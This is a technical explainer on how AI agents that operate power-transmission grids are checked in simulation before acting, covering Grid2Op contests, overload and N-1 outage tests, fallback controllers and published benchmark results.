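# Simulation checks and fallback controllers for AI agents that operate power grids

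## Background: the grid, the agent and the place of the check

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations that feed towns and industry. Companies called transmission system operators, such as RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands, monitor these grids from control rooms day and night and intervene when a line carries too much power. Since 2019 researchers, including some who work for the operators, have been training AI agents to do part of this work, mostly in simulation.

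An agent that operates a power grid is usually a neural network, and its training doesn't guarantee that any single decision is safe. Designers therefore often add a filter that first tests each action on a simulated copy of the grid. If the simulated grid stays within its limits, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter replaces the action with a more predictable option: an expert's rule, a conventional controller, or leaving the grid alone.

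### What an operator controls

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that an operator has to maintain at all times. The flow on each line must stay under the line's thermal limit, voltage must stay near its nominal value (within about 10% either way), and generation must match consumption. Power spreads over every available path, with more flowing where resistance is low, so the operator cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. The operator controls the flows indirectly, by changing the paths or by changing how much power the generators feed in.

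Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overloaded line by cost. Switching a line in or out comes first because it costs almost nothing, followed by regrouping the equipment at a substation. The lines, generators and loads at a substation attach to metal rails called busbars. Dividing them between two busbars instead of one turns the substation from one junction into two, so the power takes other routes. Line switching and regrouping are both topology actions. Redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce more and others less, is more expensive, and cutting off customers is the last resort.

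Regrouping the elements connected at a substation costs little, but choosing a regrouping is hard because there are so many. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible regroupings at a substation with two busbars as 2^(n−1) − 2^m − 1, where n is the number of elements connected there and m is the number of those that are generators or loads. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55. The busiest substations in the paper's larger test grids have more than 65,000, and an operator can combine changes at several substations. No existing solver can find the best layout of a large grid in the time a control room has.

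*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) defines the grid's default layout, the reference topology, as the one with every line in service and every substation working as a single junction. In the paper's 14-substation test grid, an agent that stayed in this topology and never acted did far better than one that acted at random, which is partly why "do nothing" is such a common substitute for a rejected action.

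### Why an overload spreads

A line's loading, written ρ, is the flow on the line divided by its thermal limit. Above 1, the line is overloaded. Current heats the metal in proportion to the square of the current, and the metal expands as it gets hotter, so the line sags. If it sags far enough, electricity arcs to the ground or to a tree, which Kelly and colleagues name as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protection equipment disconnects ("trips") the line before that happens. But generators are still producing power and customers are still consuming it, so the line's flow moves to neighbouring lines.

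Three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW between them. At 80 MW each, ρ, the ratio of flow to limit, is 0.8, and nothing looks wrong. If lightning knocks one out, the other two carry 120 MW each, and unless someone reduces that load, protection will disconnect one of them. The last line then has to carry 240 MW and trips at once. This is called a cascade, and most of the damage comes after the original fault.

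At a total of 240 MW, the three lines were within their limits, but a single fault could still have caused a blackout. Operators guard against this with the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. The same lines would satisfy the rule at a total of 190 MW, because if one failed, the other two would carry 95 MW each.

Engineers run a power flow to calculate the flows and voltages on a grid from its generation, demand and layout. The AC version solves the full nonlinear equations. The DC version is a linear approximation that is much faster but less accurate. It ignores voltage limits and reactive power (the component of power that supports voltage but does no useful work for the customer), so it cannot reveal voltage problems.

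### Grid2Op and the competitions

Nobody can let an agent learn by trial and error on a live grid. RTE therefore built Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that simulates one, and has used it since 2020 for a series of public contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. (The first contest, in 2019, ran on a predecessor.) Most of the evidence about checks and fallbacks on transmission grids comes from these contests and from later research on the same grids. van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the task grew, and Grid2Op's *Available environments* gives the grid sizes:

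| Competition | Substations | New element |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | topology actions on a small grid |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | planned maintenance |
| Late 2020, robustness track | 36 | an opponent that disconnects lines |
| Late 2020, adaptability track | 118 | unfamiliar shares of renewable power |
| 2021 | 36 | alarms to a human operator |
| 2022 | 118 | batteries, very little fossil generation |
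| 2023 | 118 | forecasts 12 steps ahead, attacks on three lines at once |

The late 2020 edition of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition is the usual point of reference. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that each step represented five minutes and each scenario lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. Each agent faced 24 hidden scenarios spread over the year. The organisers allowed 30 minutes of computing for the whole set, or roughly 37 milliseconds per step, so an agent did not have time to simulate thousands of options at every step.

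The detailed rules are in CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official page of the robustness track. The simulator disconnects a line that stays above its limit beyond a short grace period, which the page gives as two steps in its prose and three in its list of parameters. It disconnects a line above 200% of its limit immediately. After an automatic disconnection, the agent must wait 12 steps, an hour of simulated time, before it can reconnect the line. The agent may change one substation and one line per step, and then cannot change that equipment again during a cooldown of three steps. If it tries an action the rules forbid, the simulator carries out do-nothing instead. Every agent in the contest therefore had a crude fallback, but this fallback only enforces the rules and does not check whether a legal action will black out the grid.

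The scenario ends in failure when a customer loses supply, when more than one power plant disconnects, or when the grid splits into pieces. On the robustness track, the opponent makes failure more likely by disconnecting a heavily loaded line every day at an unpredictable time. A budget limits the opponent's attacks because it could otherwise force a failure whenever it chose. Grid2Op's documentation gives the example of disconnecting every line that leads to a single load.

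These settings matter when comparing results. The defaults listed in Grid2Op's *Parameters* include no cooldown and a reconnection wait of ten steps. Without a cooldown, an agent can undo a bad switching action five minutes later. With the 2020 values it must wait 15 minutes, about as long as an overloaded line stays connected, so checking the action beforehand is more useful.

The contests are also easier than real operation in some respects. The simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and demand, so the agent mainly has to keep ρ down. As van der Sar and colleagues point out, the basic rules only require the grid to survive in its current state, without the N-1 margin that operators keep in practice. The opponent partly makes up for this, since an agent that leaves no margin will eventually lose a line that the grid can't do without.

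To score an agent, the organisers first add up the cost of each scenario, which comprises energy lost in the lines, redispatch (at twice the market price of the energy moved) and, after a blackout, all the demand that goes unserved until the end of the week. They then convert cost to a score by interpolating between four points. An immediate blackout in every scenario scores −100, the do-nothing agent scores 0, finishing every scenario scores 80, and a score of 100 requires cutting energy losses by a further fifth. The best agent on the robustness track scored 59.

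Some weeks are quiet enough for do-nothing to survive, and in those weeks the 80-point mark disappears. Under Grid2Op's scoring code, an agent that merely finishes such a week earns about 0, and only lower losses earn more, so an agent that never had a blackout could average less than 80. The scale is also steep near zero. In their retrospective, Marot and colleagues concede that an agent could lose as much as 20 points in a scenario by failing only a few steps earlier than do-nothing. A score is therefore a poor measure of the share of weeks survived, and adding or removing a fallback can change one without a matching change in the other.

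### Why a trained agent can still choose badly

Most of the agents in this field come from reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of the grid, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well. Over millions of simulated steps, training adjusts its policy, the function from states to actions, so as to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

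E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

This formula has two problems for a power grid. First, it is an average, so many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose a switching habit saves 1 unit of cost in 999 weeks out of 1,000 and causes a blackout costing 500 units in the remaining week. The habit comes out 499 units ahead, so training on the average will favour it. Second, the formula discounts later outcomes. With γ at 0.99 per five-minute step, a blackout one day after a decision counts for under 6% of its true cost.

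A designer can raise the penalty for blackouts or discount future rewards less steeply, and both help, but the neural network will still only approximate the best policy. The approximation is worst in the situations that were rarest in training. These tend to be the dangerous ones, such as a cold evening when two lines are already out and a third is close to its limit. The network will still output an action in these situations, with nothing to indicate that the action is a guess.

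Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have tried to include the limits in the learning problem itself. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish cumulative constraints, which cap a total or an average over time, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. Cumulative constraints fit more easily into standard training, but most grid limits are instantaneous. A line, for example, trips because of its flow at that moment, whatever its average for the month. Penalty terms and related training methods encourage an agent to respect such limits but cannot guarantee that it does. Su and colleagues list shielding, which includes simulation checks, among the methods that can enforce a hard limit, but caution that a guarantee derived from a model may fail on the real system.

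### The loop

With a check in place, one step of operation goes like this:

1. The learned agent observes the grid: line loadings, generator output, demand, and which equipment connects to what.
2. It proposes an action. Many designs skip this while every line is below an activation threshold, and do nothing by default.
3. A simulator runs a power flow for the grid as it would be with the proposed action in place.
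4. If the simulated grid stays within its limits, the proposed action stands. Otherwise the check vetoes it and the fallback supplies another.
5. The surviving action goes to the grid, and five minutes later the loop begins again.

The check and the fallback together make up the shield. In practice, many competition agents simulate a shortlist of actions and carry out the one that gives the lowest loading, so the simulator is used to help choose actions as well as to veto them. This makes it difficult to tell how much of an agent's skill comes from its neural network.

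A veto does not by itself make the grid safe. If a line is already at ρ = 1.1, rejecting a poor remedy and doing nothing leaves it overloaded and two or three steps from tripping. The protection a shield gives depends at least as much on the quality of the fallback as on the strictness of the check.

### Two lines of descent

Control rooms used a version of this loop long before anyone trained a neural network to run a grid. An engineer who considers opening a breaker can first study the resulting flows in a power-flow program. In CodaLab's rules, the simulation function is introduced to contestants with the words "As operators do in real life". The study also has to look ahead. Kelly and colleagues note that when a line goes out for maintenance, the grid must remain secure for the whole outage, including the daily peak. Operators cannot simulate every option, so they use experience to decide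 which ones to study. The loop above works in much the same way, with the neural network in place of experience. In the 2020 competition, all of the top ten teams on both tracks ran simulations before acting. Marot and colleagues remark that the teams that used reinforcement learning "did not totally trust RL only decisions".

The other source of these designs is runtime assurance, a branch of computer science for software too complicated to verify in advance. Its best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. A small decision module lets an unverified advanced controller run, but switches to a simple trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which the trusted one could no longer recover it. Engineers then have to prove only the switch and the simple controller correct.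 In the 2010s, researchers in formal verification applied the idea to reinforcement learning and called it shielding. A shield uses a model of the environment and a precisely stated safety rule to block or correct any action that would break the rule. Researchers working on microgrids, small local grids that can run on their own, have kept the proof that goes with Simplex. Competition agents for large transmission grids have mostly kept only the layout. They look a step or so ahead in a simulator and fall back on actions that nobody has proved safe.

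## Testing a proposed action in a power-flow simulation

To check a proposed action, the shield works out how heavily each line would be loaded five minutes from now if the action went ahead. The calculation has five steps:

1. Copy the observed state of the grid: line flows, generator output, demand, the busbar each element connects to, and the counters for overloads and cooldowns.
2. Apply the proposed action to the copy. A topology action changes the layout, and a redispatch changes the output of generators.
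3. Replace present demand and generation with the forecast for the next step.
4. Solve the power flow for the new layout.
5. Read off ρ for every line and note the highest value.

The forecast in step 3 matters most when demand is changing quickly. An action that keeps every line within its limit at 17:55 may not at 18:00. If the forecast is wrong, the check can pass a bad action or block a good one.

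In Grid2Op, an agent runs all five steps by calling one function, obs.simulate. According to Grid2Op's *Observation*, the function returns a result in the same form as a real step: a simulated observation (including ρ for every line), a reward, a flag called "done" that is true if the simulated grid has failed, and a set of diagnostic messages. It normally simulates one step ahead.

### What counts as a failure

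The most common reason for a veto is an overload. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a simple check that simulates one step and rejects the action if any line's loading (ρ) exceeds a limit. The limit is 1.0 in the main description and 0.98 in the implementation notes. A severe overload can also set off a cascade. To model this, the contest simulator in *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) repeatedly switches off overloaded lines and recomputes the flows.

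The AC power-flow equations are nonlinear, so the solver finds the answer by repeated approximation and may fail to converge. Often this means that the grid could not supply the demand at any workable voltage, but it can also be a numerical problem in the solver. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, a study on the 14-substation grid, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) had to discard three of their thousand scenarios because the power flow failed to converge through no fault of the agent. A check still has to treat non-convergence as a failure, because without a solution it has no line loadings to assess.

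An action can also cut off part of the grid. Moving a load to a busbar with nothing else on it leaves the customer without supply, and opening the last line to an area turns the area into an island. Line loadings do not reliably reveal this, because disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines that supplied them. After a simulated blackout, Grid2Op returns an observation with every line disconnected and all demand and generation at zero, so a check that used only ρ would find no overload. The check must read the "done" flag first. De Jong and colleagues count a failed grid as having infinite loading. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and also counts a redispatch as a failure if the generators cannot change their output fast enough to keep supply and demand in balance.

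A proposed action may be illegal, for example because the substation it would change is still in its cooldown. Grid2Op replaces an illegal action with do-nothing, so the simulated loadings are those of do-nothing and may look fine. The diagnostic messages include a separate flag for this case.

Illegal actions can be common. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* that a standard way of writing a regrouping action assigns a busbar to every element at the substation, including lines that are out of service. Grid2Op rejects such actions, so one disconnected line invalidated every regrouping at the substations on both its ends, just when the agent was most likely to need one. When the researchers removed the assignments for disconnected lines, an existing reinforcement learning agent's mean score on the 2022 contest's test weeks rose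 from 37.1 to 39.4, with no change to its neural network.

### Simulating other conditions

Grid2Op has a second tool, the Simulator object, for conditions that differ from the forecast. The agent supplies its own figures for demand and generation, and the object returns the loadings and whether the power flow converged. Grid2Op's *Simulator* lists cooldowns, the opponent and the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines among the things the object leaves out, so a line at ρ = 2.5 stays in service at that loading. The object is therefore useful for measuring how much margin an action leaves, but unsuitable for checking whether the rules allow it.

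Grid2Op's documentation suggests testing an action by raising all demand and generation by 5% in the simulation and looking for overloads. Its *Model Based / Planning methods* page extends this to a series of increases from 1% to 10%, and the agent chooses the action that keeps the grid within limits up to the largest increase. An agent can also disconnect lines in the Simulator to see whether the new layout would withstand their loss.

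### An example with three buses

The DC approximation makes the check simple enough to do by hand. In a small example, three buses (connection points) form a triangle. The three lines between them have equal reactance, which in this approximation determines how power divides between paths. A generator at bus 1 sends 150 MW to customers at bus 3, and nothing produces or consumes power at bus 2. Line 1–3 can carry up to 95 MW, and the other two lines can carry up to 80 MW each.

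In the DC approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends, divided by the line's reactance. Bus 2 passes on all the power it receives, so lines 1–2 and 2–3 carry the same flow, f. The angle difference from bus 1 to bus 3 is the sum of the differences along those two lines, so the direct line carries 2f. The two paths together carry 3f = 150 MW, so f = 50 MW. The direct line therefore carries 100 MW, which overloads its 95 MW limit (ρ = 1.05).

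Suppose the learned agent proposes to open line 1–2. All 150 MW then has to use the direct line, which raises ρ to 1.58, so the check rejects the action. If the agent instead proposes to move 15 MW of generation from bus 1 to a second generator at bus 3, only 135 MW has to cross the grid. Two thirds of that, or 90 MW, uses the direct line, so ρ is 0.947 and the action passes.

| Action | Flow on line 1–3 | Highest ρ | At or below 1? | Lower than do-nothing? |
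|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 100 MW | 1.05 | no | – |
| Open line 1–2 | 150 MW | 1.58 | no | no |
| Move 5 MW of generation | 96.7 MW | 1.02 | no | yes |
| Move 15 MW of generation | 90 MW | 0.947 | yes | yes |

Doing nothing also fails the test. If the shield blocks the line opening and takes no other action, line 1–3 will eventually trip and all 150 MW will shift to the path through bus 2, loading both lines on that path to ρ = 1.88.

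Whether an action passes also depends on the limit. Moving 15 MW would fail under a limit of 0.90, which some agents use to keep a margin. Meeting that limit would require moving about 22 MW.

An AC calculation would give slightly different flows because it includes losses and voltage. It would also give a warning when the real grid has no workable operating point, which a DC check cannot detect because the DC equations always have a solution as long as the grid is in one piece.

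### Absolute and relative tests

Write ρ̂(a) for the highest simulated line loading after action a, and ∅ for do-nothing. The absolute test accepts an action if

ρ̂(a) ≤ ρ_max

where ρ_max is a fixed threshold, usually 1 or a little less. The relative test accepts it if

ρ̂(a) < ρ̂(∅)

so the action only has to leave the grid better off than do-nothing would.

The absolute test works well while the grid is healthy, but once a line is overloaded, it can reject actions that would relieve the overload. Suppose the generators in the triangle can shift only 5 MW per step. The first shift would lower ρ from 1.05 to 1.02. This is still above 1, so the absolute test rejects it and the shield does nothing. The same thing happens at each following step, and the line stays at 1.05 until it trips. The relative test allows the first shift, and a second one lowers ρ to 0.98, ending the overload within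 two steps.

The agent that Hassouna and colleagues built has this weakness because it accepts an action only if it brings the highest ρ below 0.90, and otherwise does nothing. If a line were at 1.20 and the best available action would bring it to 0.95, the agent would leave it at 1.20. Despite this strict threshold, the agent scored 43.8 on average, against 37.9 for a rule-based agent that always took the action with the lowest simulated loading. The two agents also differed in other ways in how they chose actions, so the experiment cannot show how a relative test would have changed the score.

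The relative test alone is too strict in quiet conditions. For example, returning a substation to the reference topology may raise the highest ρ from 0.60 to 0.65. That increase is harmless and the action may be worth taking, but it would fail the relative test. Hassouna and colleagues use an absolute limit of 0.80 for this step. A sensible general rule is to accept an action that passes either test.

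de Jong and colleagues use a close relative of that rule in an agent they call Verify. It replaces an action with do-nothing only if the simulated loading is above 1 and also above the grid's *present* highest loading. This saves a simulation, because the agent already knows the present loading. The shortcut can go wrong when demand is rising. If demand at bus 3 in the triangle is about to grow to 156 MW, do-nothing will lead to ρ = 1.09. Moving 5 MW of generation would hold it to 1.06. But 1.06 is above the present 1.05, so Verify would reject the shift and end up at 1.09. Comparing the action with a simulated do-nothing avoids the mistake.

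The highest ρ also says nothing about the other lines. An action that lowers the worst line from 1.30 to 1.25 passes the relative test even if it pushes three more lines to 1.20. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 edition of the contests, which contains no learned agent, therefore compares a cost that covers every line. Its main term is

200 · Σ w · (ρ − 1)²

summed over the overloaded lines, where the weight w grows from 1 towards 4 as a line gets closer to tripping. With w at 1 throughout, do-nothing in this case costs 18 and the action costs 36.5, so the controller would reject it. The full cost also gives credit for spare capacity and charges for wasted renewable power and redispatch. The controller looks two steps ahead, and the search adopts an action only if its cost is below that of do-nothing by a small tolerance, which prevents switching for the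 sake of a rounding error.

### The cost of simulation

Checking one action takes little time. On an Apple M1 processor, de Jong and colleagues' neural network took an average of 0.57 milliseconds to choose an action without a check and 11.4 milliseconds with one. In tests with random line outages, the check raised the share of days that the agent completed from 86.3% to 89.6%. An agent that simulated every possible action took 677 milliseconds, and one that also simulated the loss of lines took 4.7 seconds.

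These times are short enough when a step lasts five minutes, but the test grid had only 14 substations, and the number of actions grows much faster than the grid. One study lists 66,978 actions for the 36-substation grid. Simulating them all at about 11 milliseconds each would take 12 minutes, and the overloaded line would have tripped by then. The 2020 competition allowed agents roughly 37 milliseconds per step, enough for about three simulations at that speed, although an agent could save up time during quiet periods. Grid2Op also lets organisers limit the number of simulations per step and per scenario.

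A designer could run the simulation itself with the DC approximation, but it would then miss voltage problems. More often, the agent ranks the actions with a quick method and simulates only the most promising. The quick method can be fairly crude because a harmful action that it ranks highly still has to pass the simulation, though a poor ranking may keep a useful action from being simulated at all.

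For a line opening, the quick method can be simple arithmetic, without solving the power flow again. A line-outage distribution factor gives the share of a disconnected line's flow that will move to another line. In the triangle, all the flow on line 1–2 would move to line 1–3, so the factor is 1 and the new flow on line 1–3 is 100 + 1 × 50 = 150 MW. Krame Kadurha and colleagues calculate such factors from the DC approximation. They then test in AC at most three line openings, all of which should leave every line below its limit. Their controller adds regroupings from a library of 907 that had relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations, along with changes to generation and storage. On the contest's 118-substation grid, it made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

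Because of a quirk in the contest platform, the controller's distribution factors stayed fixed at their values for the initial layout, even after the agent changed the layout, so some of the controller's estimates must have been wrong. The controller still completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, probably in part because the AC simulation did not depend on those factors.

A neural network can also rank the actions. In Hassouna and colleagues' system, the network sorts 2,030 actions from most to least promising. The agent simulates them in that order and carries out the first that brings the highest ρ below 0.90. With a good ranking, it usually needs only a few simulations. If no action is good enough, it simulates all 2,030, so the check is slowest when the grid is in the most trouble. Simulating only a fixed number of the top-ranked actions would prevent this.

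*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes one of the two best agents in the 2021 contest, which used a neural network to predict the effect of actions on line margins, explored combinations of them, and then simulated only the top candidates. Recent work with language models follows the same pattern. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), which concerns reconnecting customers on local grids, a program first shortlists feasible actions without running a power flow. Language-model agents combine these into plans, and an AC simulation tests every plan before the system carries one out. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can repair a grid model whose power flow does not converge, runs the simulation earlier. A tool simulates a limited set of legal actions and gives the agent a ranked list to choose from.

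### Predicting the result instead of simulating it

Another way to save time is to train a model that predicts the simulator's answer. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, simulated many actions in stressed states and trained a graph neural network, a type of network that follows the connections of the grid, to predict the highest ρ after each action. The method then gives every action a weight proportional to

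exp(−predicted ρ / τ)

These weights are the "Gibbs prior" in the paper's title. The constant τ controls how sharply they favour low-risk actions. With τ = 0.1, for example, an action with a predicted ρ of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of one at 1.1.

When the loading crosses a threshold, the method keeps the actions with the lowest predicted risk, 64 out of 209 on the 14-substation grid and 512 out of 66,978 on the 36-substation grid. A second neural network scores these actions, and the method combines the scores with the risk weights to choose one. Dogoulis and Cordy trained the second network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the whole system with PPO alone and with a "greedy oracle" that simulates every candidate action. For the 118-substation grid, they replaced the oracle with LJN, a specialised agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 contest.

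| Grid | Controller | Average reward (thousands) | Decision time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | PPO alone | 106.9 | 0.009 ms |
| | Greedy oracle | 127.8 | 0.190 ms |
| | Gibbs prior | 127.8 | 0.032 ms |
| 36 substations | PPO alone | 120.5 | 4.081 ms |
| | Greedy oracle | 158.5 | 184.199 ms |
| | Gibbs prior | 150.0 | 0.924 ms |
| 118 substations | PPO alone | 23.8 | 18.477 ms |
| | LJN | 137.4 | 81.495 ms |
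| | Gibbs prior | 84.6 | 32.405 ms |

On the 14-substation grid, the Gibbs-prior method matched the oracle in a sixth of the time, and both kept the grid running through every test week. On the 36-substation grid, it earned 94.6% of the oracle's reward in about 1/200 of the time. On the much harder 118-substation grid, it kept the grid running for an average of 435 of 2,017 steps (about a day and a half), compared with 718 for LJN and 113 for PPO alone. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their limit of one action per step, where the contest allowed several. Each result comes from only five test weeks.

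The average decision times almost certainly include many steps in which the controller did nothing. To simulate 66,978 actions in 184 milliseconds, the oracle would have had to finish each one in less than three microseconds, which is far too fast for an AC power flow. If so, the 200-fold speedup reflects how often each controller had to intervene as well as how long each decision took. That would also explain why PPO alone appears slower than the full method on the 36-substation grid, even though it does less computation per decision. The grid probably ran into trouble more often under PPO alone, so PPO had to intervene more often.

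The method as described also does not include a shield. Dogoulis and Cordy use the simulator to train the risk model, but then rely on the model's predictions to choose an action. Those predictions, like the learned agent, can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A designer who wanted a shield would still have to simulate the chosen action before carrying it out, which would take one power flow instead of 66,978.

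## Testing the action against the loss of a line

A check that simulates only the next step assumes that every line now in service will stay in service. An action can pass this check and still leave the grid in a state where losing one line, for example to lightning, could start a cascade. In the triangle of three buses, moving 15 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 3 lowered ρ on the direct line, 1–3, from 1.05 to 0.947, and the check accepted the action. Bus 1 still sends 135 MW to bus 3, with 90 MW on line 1–3 and 45 MW going through bus 2. If line 1–3 fails, all 135 MW has to go through bus 2, over two lines with limits of 80 MW each. Both lines reach ρ = 1.69, and once protection disconnects either one, bus 3 gets no power from bus 1.

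To catch this, the check has to remove each line in turn from the simulated grid and solve the power flow again:

| Power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 | Highest ρ, all lines in service | Highest ρ after losing line 1–3 | Highest ρ after losing line 1–2 or 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW (do-nothing) | 1.05 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| 135 MW | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| 95 MW | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 80 MW | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

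Only a transfer of 80 MW or less satisfies the N-1 rule. Moving 7.5 MW of generation would clear the original overload, but passing the outage test requires moving 70 MW.

### Searching for the mildest worst case

Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, set out the search for the 36-substation competition grid. In words, it goes like this:

1. Take a topology action from the list of candidates.
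2. Combine it with the disconnection of one line from a list of possible outages, and simulate the next step.
3. Record the highest line loading anywhere in the grid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other line on the outage list. The highest loading recorded is the action's worst case.
5. Do the same for every other candidate action.
6. Choose the action with the lowest worst case.

Written as a formula, with ρ̂(a, k) for the highest simulated loading after action a and the loss of line k, the chosen action is

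a* = argmin_a max_k ρ̂(a, k)

Testing N actions against M outages takes N × M power flows. The 36-substation grid has 59 lines and 66,918 possible regroupings, nearly 98% of them at a single substation, so a full search would take about 3.9 million power flows. At 11 milliseconds each, the speed of a simulation on the much smaller 14-substation grid, one decision would take 12 hours of computing. Testing only the ten lines that the competition's opponent can attack would reduce the time to two hours.

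Lehna and colleagues therefore ran the search in advance. They added 300 actions from the results to a library of 208 that had worked well in ordinary simulations, and their rule-based agent tries the 300 first. This raised the agent's mean score from 38.4 to 41.9. Searching in advance is a weaker check than testing each action against an outage before taking it, because the 300 actions left a good margin in the states that the search visited but may leave none in the grid's current state. From the paper's description, the agent seems to simulate only the case with no line lost before it acts.

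The alternative is to run the test at the moment of decision, on fewer actions. One version of the agent that Hassouna and colleagues built for the 118-substation grid tests only the neural network's ten highest-ranked actions. The grid has 186 lines, but the researchers left out one whose loss always sets off a cascade. Testing ten actions against the loss of each of the other 185 lines takes 1,850 simulations, compared with about 375,000 for all 2,030 actions. The mean score rose only from 43.8 to 44.4, a small gain compared with the variation between runs.

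A regrouping action that assigns a busbar to every line can reconnect the line that the test has just disconnected. The example code in Grid2Op's documentation removes such assignments before simulating.

### An agent that prepares for outages

On the 14-substation grid, the full search is short enough to run at every decision, and de Jong and colleagues built a rule-based agent that uses it. This N-1 agent does nothing while the highest line loading is below 0.97. Above that, it simulates every action and keeps those that leave all lines below their limits. The paper calls these actions secure, though the agent has not yet tested them against the loss of a line. It then simulates the outages for each remaining action and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading.

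Sometimes no action is secure, or every secure action has at least one outage that would black out the grid immediately. The agent then chooses greedily, taking the action with the lowest loading in the plain simulation.

The N-1 agent can choose an action that is not N-1 secure, because it uses the outage test to rank actions and almost never to rule one out. If an action's worst outage leaves a line at ρ = 1.69, the agent still chooses that action when every other action has a worse worst case. Only an outage that causes immediate failure is given an infinite loading.

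The outage list also omits some lines, so the agent does not prepare for losing them. When de Jong and colleagues ran a greedy agent with one line out all day, it failed on almost every day for most of the lines on the low-voltage side. They dropped from the list the lines that the greedy agent could not do without. Keeping them would have made the ranking less useful, because an outage that no action can fix can give every action the same worst case.

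The researchers compared the N-1 agent with a greedy agent that uses the same 0.97 threshold and skips the outage test. With no outages, the N-1 agent completed every day and the greedy agent 99.7% of them. In a harder test, an opponent disconnected one of six lines at random, twice a day, for four hours each time:

| Agent | Days completed with random outages |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 46.6% |
| Greedy | 81.8% |
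| N-1 | 92.4% |

The greedy agent took over from the N-1 agent whenever a line was out, so both followed the same rule during the emergency. The ten-point gap must therefore come from the layouts the N-1 agent had chosen beforehand. This is good evidence for outage testing, but the opponent attacked only the six lines, whose loss the greedy agent could usually handle, so it never caused the hardest outages.

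Besides being slower, the N-1 agent took twice as many actions as the greedy agent in the scenarios without outages (51,716 against 25,843). The layout with the mildest worst case often left a line above 0.97, so the agent had to act again five minutes later.

### Other ways to score an action

An agent can also score an action by the number of outages that cause no overload, instead of by the worst case. The example agent in Grid2Op's documentation does this for five chosen lines, which it disconnects one at a time. In the triangle, a transfer of 95 MW causes no overload in two of the three possible outages, and one of 135 MW causes an overload in all three. A count can still distinguish the candidate actions when one outage causes an overload under all of them, but it treats an overload of 1% the same as one of 80%.

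*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) adds up the overloads instead. For each line, it takes the highest flow that any outage would cause, subtracts the line's limit, and sums the positive results. In the triangle, doing nothing scores 70 + 70 + 55 = 195 MW, the 15 MW shift scores 150 MW, and an 80 MW transfer scores zero. The score therefore shows that the 15 MW shift reduces the overloads, although the shift still fails the N-1 rule.

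A program can rule out some actions without a power flow calculation. Opening line 1–2 in the triangle leaves line 1–3 as the only link between the generator at bus 1 and the customers, so losing that line would cut them off no matter how lightly it was loaded. Westerbeck and colleagues use a standard graph algorithm to find such links, and they discard every layout that a single outage would split. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies a similar rule to the learned agents' list of actions, excluding any that would leave a generator or load connected to only one line. The paper calls the result structural N-1 security. Checking for it takes little computation, but it doesn't prevent overloads. The 15 MW shift would pass any such test because it doesn't change the layout.

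### Screening with outage distribution factors

The same line-outage distribution factors (LODFs) that help to rank line openings also make the outage test much faster. *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) gives the formula. If line k fails, the new flow on line l is

f_l(after) = f_l + LODF(l, k) · f_k

where f_l and f_k are the flows before the failure. After the 15 MW shift in the triangle, the flow on line 1–2 following the loss of line 1–3 is 45 + 1 × 90 = 135 MW, the same answer as before. The factor can also be negative, which means that losing line k reduces the flow on line l or reverses it.

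The factors depend on the layout of the grid and the reactance of its lines. Suppose line k is in service and 1 MW enters the grid at one end of it and leaves at the other. Let h_l be the part that flows on line l, and h_k the part that flows on line k itself. Then

LODF(l, k) = h_l / (1 − h_k)

For line 1–3, two thirds of the megawatt takes the direct route and one third goes through bus 2, so the factor is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. If line k is the only connection between its two ends, h_k is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Losing such a line splits the grid. Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) note in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* that outage studies typically ignore these lines.

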